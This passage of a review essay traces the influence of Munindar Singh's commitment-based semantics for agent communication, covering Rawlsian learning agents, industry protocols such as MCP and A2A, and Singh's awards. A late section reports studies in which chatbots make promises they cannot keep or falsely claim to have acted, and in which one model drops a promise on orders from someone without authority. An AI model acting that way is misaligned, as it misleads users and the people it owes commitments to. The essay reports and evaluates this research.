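The agents learn by reinforcement: a neural network estimates which action will bring the most reward in the long run. All of them earn rewards for things like finding and eating berries. The Rawlsian agents, which Woodgate and colleagues call RAWL·E, also reward or punish themselves. The total is

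r′ = r + F

where r is the ordinary reward. F is +0.4 if the action improved the position of the worst-off agent, −0.4 if the agent could have improved it but chose to do something else, and 0 otherwise. The authors compare the positive value to happiness at helping others and the negative value to guilt.

They compared societies of these agents with societies of ordinary learners in two settings. In one, short agents could see only the berries on the ground and tall agents only those in trees. In the other, each agent had its own allotment, and some allotments grew more berries than others. They ran each simulation 2,000 times, for at most 50 steps each time. They scaled the rewards to give the Rawlsian agents less ordinary reward than the others, so that having an extra source of reward would not by itself make them do better.

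The Rawlsian societies did better on social welfare, fairness and robustness, and their worst-off members fared better. The last result is not very surprising, because the researchers trained the agents to produce it. The gain in total welfare is more interesting, since helping the worst-off could easily have left the group worse off overall.

However, the setting strongly favours the method. Each agent can see exactly how well every other agent is doing, which avoids the problem of inferring what others want. Starvation also looks like a weak threat, because the published figures give each agent enough health at the start for 500 steps, ten times the length of a test run. Unless a figure is a misprint, no agent could die during a test run.

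The experiment also uses "norm" very differently from the work on commitments. Here a norm is a behaviour, recorded as a condition and an action, that at least 90% of the society has adopted, which with four agents means all of them. It involves no debtor, creditor or promise. The study's main connections to Singh's commitments are a shared interest in how autonomous parties can live together and Ajmeri's training.

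Woodgate and colleagues also criticize a method that Singh, Ajmeri and Rishabh Agrawal published in 2022, which judges norms by adding up the payoffs of everyone affected. They object that a high total can hide unfair treatment of some agents.

Ajmeri still works with Singh, too. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), including Murukannaiah and Singh, ask how to detect and correct a mismatch between a system's norms and its members' values. They would both revise the norms and influence the values. Influencing values differs greatly from the commitment-based approach, which made no demands on what participants privately want, and it needs a good account of who may influence whom. Like the 2020 paper, this one sets out problems for research.

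### The next generation

Several of Singh's former students now train researchers themselves. Jessica Woodgate, whose doctorate Ajmeri supervises with Paul Marshall, is the clearest example of someone continuing the work on norms outside Singh's university. In *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), she describes the aim of her doctorate as putting principles from moral philosophy into artificial agents. Ajmeri also supervises Joseph Trevorrow and, with Weiru Liu, Yining Yuan. The University of Bristol group's website, *Welcome to Social AI and Multi-Agent Systems Research at Bristol!*, lists their interests as normative systems and value alignment.

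Singh supervised others jointly with his former students. Ajmeri co-advised Sz-Ting Tzeng, who wrote her dissertation on how norms emerge and then took a postdoc at Umeå University in Sweden. Chopra co-advised Christie, whose work won North Carolina State's award for the best computer science dissertation. Murukannaiah co-advised three master's students there, but they worked on machine learning topics such as recognising what a phone's user is doing.

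Work on commitments and protocols has not spread in the same way. Chopra's other notable doctoral student, Georgi Kanchev, worked on extracting software requirements from online discussions, while Christie has continued to work on protocols in Singh's laboratory.

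## How far has the approach spread, and what do Singh's awards recognise?

Researchers whom Singh had not trained were building on commitments within five years of his 1998 paper. Fornara and Colombetti (2003), in *Defining Interaction Protocols using a Commitment-based Agent Communication Language*, used them to define a general message language for open systems. They agreed with Singh that meaning should be public, but wanted each type of message to mean the same thing in every application, so they defined a standard library of acts, such as informing, requesting, promising and accepting, and built protocols from it. They say they went further than Yolum and Singh by fully specifying the preconditions and effects of every act and by giving designers a way to check whether a protocol is sound.

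Their commitments also have a state that Singh's lack. A request creates an "unset" commitment with the receiver as debtor, and it binds nobody until the receiver accepts. A proposal combines a request with a promise. Suppose that a seller proposes to sell a book for $10:

| Event | Buyer's commitment to pay | Seller's commitment to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Seller proposes the sale | Unset: the buyer has not agreed | Pending: depends on the buyer's acceptance |
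| Buyer accepts | Pending: depends on delivery | Active: the seller owes the book |
| Seller delivers | Active: the buyer owes $10 | Fulfilled |
| Buyer pays | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |

In Singh's version of this sale, only the seller made a commitment, whereas in Fornara and Colombetti's the buyer's acceptance binds both sides. Their method also handles an auction, in which the auctioneer accepts the highest bid so far on condition that it accepts no higher bid later. But they also brought back a diagram of the actions agents may perform at each stage, which removed some of the flexibility that commitment machines were meant to provide.

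Yolum and Singh had used the event calculus to specify protocols and plan exchanges. In *Representing and Monitoring Social Commitments using the Event Calculus* (2013), Federico Chesani, Paola Mello, Marco Montali and Paolo Torroni used it to track the state of commitments while agents interact. An outsider needs this information to check compliance as Singh had proposed.

Matteo Baldoni and Cristina Baroglio's group in Turin is harder to count as independent. With Elisa Marengo and Viviana Patti, they developed commitment protocols that specify separately how each message affects commitments and which message orders are acceptable. But they had already written a paper with Singh, Chopra and Nirmit Desai in 2009, on whether agents that follow a protocol can work together, and Baldoni later helped build Orpheus and Azorus. Despite these collaborations, Chopra and colleagues still list the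 Turin group's earlier protocols, which are state machines, among the approaches they consider too inflexible.

### Little sign of use in industry

These groups show that commitments interested other researchers, but they don't show that programmers adopted them. In 2025, 27 years after Singh's critique, Chopra and colleagues acknowledged that popular platforms for programming agents still use mentalist semantics. Jason, the language on which they built Orpheus and Azorus, has a message system inspired by KQML.

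They also called for standards based on protocols and norms, which they thought would make the field's work attractive to practitioners. This suggests that no standard of this kind was widely used at the time. Singh's work has had commercial value. In the best-documented case, according to NC State University, Facebook acquired 35 of his patents in 2017. The patents covered mobile services and had nothing to do with commitments.

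Meanwhile, companies have begun to connect AI agents built on language models, and two protocols have become the most popular with developers. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 to connect models to tools and data. Google developed Agent2Agent (A2A) to let agents find one another and hand over tasks.

An A2A agent that needs time for a job returns a task with an ID and later reports the task's state, such as completed, failed or waiting for input. These states somewhat resemble the life cycle of a commitment, but they track the progress of the work, not what one party owes another. If a task fails, its state does not show whether the agent broke a promise or had only agreed to try.

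*A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes building the same system with each protocol. One agent turned a written description into a software model, two others checked its syntax and its content, and a coordinator sent any errors back for another attempt. The MCP version was simpler, but the programmers had to write their own code to keep track of conversations and tasks. A2A provided more of this tracking but was much more complex. Predoaia and colleagues explain social semantics in their background section and say that many modern approaches prefer it, but the requirements they used to compare the protocols, such as discovering agents and controlling access, do not include commitments.

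Other critics of the industry protocols have found different gaps. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, surveyed 18 protocols and found that most have good support for delivering and formatting messages but little for ensuring that agents interpret them the same way. For instance, if an agent is told to book a flight to Springfield, the protocol doesn't help it ask which Springfield. Commitments would not solve that problem, but they would still be needed if it were solved, because two agents may agree on the city and still disagree about whether one of them has promised to book the flight.

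In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) asked whether MCP, A2A and three other protocols could support groups of agents that make decisions together. They looked for six things: membership, deliberation, voting, preservation of dissent, escalation to humans, and audit. None of the protocols fully supported any of the six, and none had any support for voting, dissent or escalation. Commitments are not on the list, and Kang and Diponegoro treat the enforcement of norms as part of deliberation and voting. According to their analysis, A2A allows extensions that add new data and state machines. A designer could presumably use one to record commitments.

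Researchers on multiagent systems have complained that the builders of language-model agents ignore their work. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, asks whether the builders are reinventing the wheel. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, object that these agents talk to one another in ordinary language, with no guarantee of what a message means. In their example, someone who wants to avoid a visitor has an agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should look up the time, but it might instead ask the visitor and explain who wants to know, which would be embarrassing.

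The Dignums propose bringing back formal meanings, but the languages they offer as models are KQML and FIPA ACL, which belong to the tradition Singh criticized. This is surprising because Frank Dignum and eight co-authors agreed in *Research Directions in Agent Communication* that FIPA's semantics is unsuitable for open systems. Even researchers who want to revive the older work do not necessarily turn to commitments. The Dignums also admit that their field has failed to communicate its results.

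### The argument over workflows

Chopra and colleagues also object to workflows, which many developers use to coordinate language-model agents. A workflow is a graph that fixes which agent performs which task and when. They argue that workflows are too rigid because they limit agents' autonomy and their ability to respond to exceptions. They say that researchers have known about these shortcomings for decades, and that poor coordination would waste the abilities of modern agents. They would prefer agents that can reason about protocols.

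This is persuasive when different companies own the agents, since no company can impose its graph on the others, but less so within a single company. The system that Predoaia and colleagues built always drafts a model, then checks its syntax, then checks its content, and it is hard to see what the agents would gain by choosing another order. Dignum and Dignum also stress that language models are unpredictable, which gives developers a reason to restrict them.

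Chopra and colleagues rely here on older research about workflows. A comparison of workflows and protocols, using the same language models on a task where something goes wrong, would be much better evidence.

### Commitments in language-model agents

A few researchers have begun to apply commitments to language models, though a paper can cite Singh's definition without using his method. Predoaia and colleagues, for example, describe social semantics but do not build anything with it.

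In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the definition as a measuring tool to study chatbots that make promises they cannot keep, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a program that runs only when the user writes to it. They base their definition of a commitment on Singh's 1999 paper and later work by Fornara and Colombetti, and include a time limit and terms of release. They call a commitment *empty* if nothing in the agent's tools or the system that runs it could carry out the action.

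They wrote or collected 293 requests for things like reminders and callbacks, and tested them in five setups. One had no tools, and another had only basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. A reply failed if it made an empty promise, falsely claimed to have done something, or promised something feasible without using the tool that would make it happen.

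Four fairly small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of replies when they had no tools and no information about what the system could do. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4%. It mostly avoided failure by declining or asking questions. Every model sometimes made a promise without the necessary tool call. Telling the open-weight models about their limits cut their failures nearly in half when they could do nothing, but made no difference when they had a scheduler.

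The comparison between models needs some caution because GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge and graded its own replies. The percentages also do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues searched two large public collections of chatbot conversations for suitable requests and found none that passed their review. They wrote just over half of the final set from templates and took the rest from voice-assistant commands and customer-support requests.

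Singh's test of compliance requires only an agent's messages, but Tang and colleagues' test also requires knowing the agent's tools and whether it will run again. A company could use their test to check its own chatbot and catch a promise the chatbot can't keep before anyone relies on it. The test would not help an outsider, who could detect the problem only when the reminder failed to arrive.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested what six models do when an assistant has promised something to one member of a team and somebody then cancels it. Without a stated policy, one small model still carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the person it was owed to had cancelled it, while GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs when told to by a colleague who had no right to cancel it. Having the agent keep its own record of commitments stopped four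 of the five models tested with it from carrying out validly cancelled promises. One model's accuracy rose from 49% with only a written policy on who may cancel to 83% with both the policy and the record.

The agents use the record of commitments to decide what to do, which goes beyond borrowing a definition. This also gives practical importance to a detail of Singh's 1999 paper, that only the creditor or the group may release a debtor. However, the two studies share many authors, mostly at Kean University in New Jersey, so they are evidence of interest from only one group.

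Ben Khaled and Monticolo (2026), in *G2CP*, come closer to Singh's original purpose because they use commitments to define messages. Their agents help with industrial maintenance and send one another precise operations on a shared graph of parts, faults and repairs, instead of sentences. An agent that informs another of a result is committed to the result being in the graph, and the receiver can check this by repeating the operation.

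A request, however, immediately commits the receiver to carry it out or return an error. Fornara and Colombetti would have let the receiver refuse. Automatic obligation is reasonable when one organisation runs all the agents, but would be unacceptable between independent companies. Some of the rules for sending messages also refer to what the sender believes, the kind of condition Singh wanted to remove.

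Ben Khaled and Monticolo report that their protocol cut the text exchanged between agents by 73% and improved accuracy by 34% compared with agents that wrote freely. They tested it on 500 synthetic scenarios and 21 real maintenance cases. They measured the protocol as a whole, so the gains may come more from the shared graph than from the commitments.

The most ambitious of these proposals, Liu's *The Civilization Framework* (2026), is about agents with different owners. It describes a system in which each person has a permanent record of commitments that any of their agents can act on. When two people's agents deal with each other, both records must show the same commitments, and both sides must sign any change that matters. Liu says this puts Singh's social semantics into a running system.

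Liu also criticises the earlier research for never settling whose record should hold the commitments. This is a fair question for language-model agents, which may exist only for the length of a task and cannot owe anything afterwards. But Liu's working software covers only one person's agents. The part that connects different people, where public commitments matter most, still exists only as a design.

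### The awards

Singh's awards reflect what other researchers think of his work. The most relevant is the Influential Paper Award he received in 2016 for the 1998 paper. According to IFAAMAS's *Awards* (2016), a paper must be at least ten years old and may qualify by presenting a new way of thinking that has proved influential. IFAAMAS reports that the committee praised Singh for a major departure from earlier approaches and for focusing on the "public, external manifestation of agent behaviors".

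This is good evidence that specialists thought the paper had changed their field, because they judged it 18 years after it appeared. But they praised the argument for public meaning, which many researchers accept, and did not mention commitments in their statement.

In 2020 Singh won the ACM/SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award, for researchers whose "current work is an important influence on the field". The citation in AAMAS's *ACM SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award 2020* (2020) credits his work on interaction protocols, norms and trust. It does not name commitments, although they are one kind of norm and the basis of many of his protocols. The committee added that his work had influenced service-oriented computing, software engineering and distributed computing, but gave no examples.

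The citation also mentions his service to the field, including as general co-chair of the AAMAS conference in 2005 and as a member of the IFAAMAS board. The award therefore recognised his service as well as his research, and it came from a community he had helped to build.

His other honours are broader still. The IEEE's services computing community gave him a Research Innovation Award in 2020. According to Academia Europaea's *Munindar Singh*, he became a fellow of the IEEE in 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2017 and the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2020, while ACM named him among its 2021 fellows and Academia Europaea elected him a foreign member the same year. Fellowships reward a whole career, so they cannot show how much any one idea contributed. The two agent-research awards did not require evidence that anyone outside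 research uses commitments.
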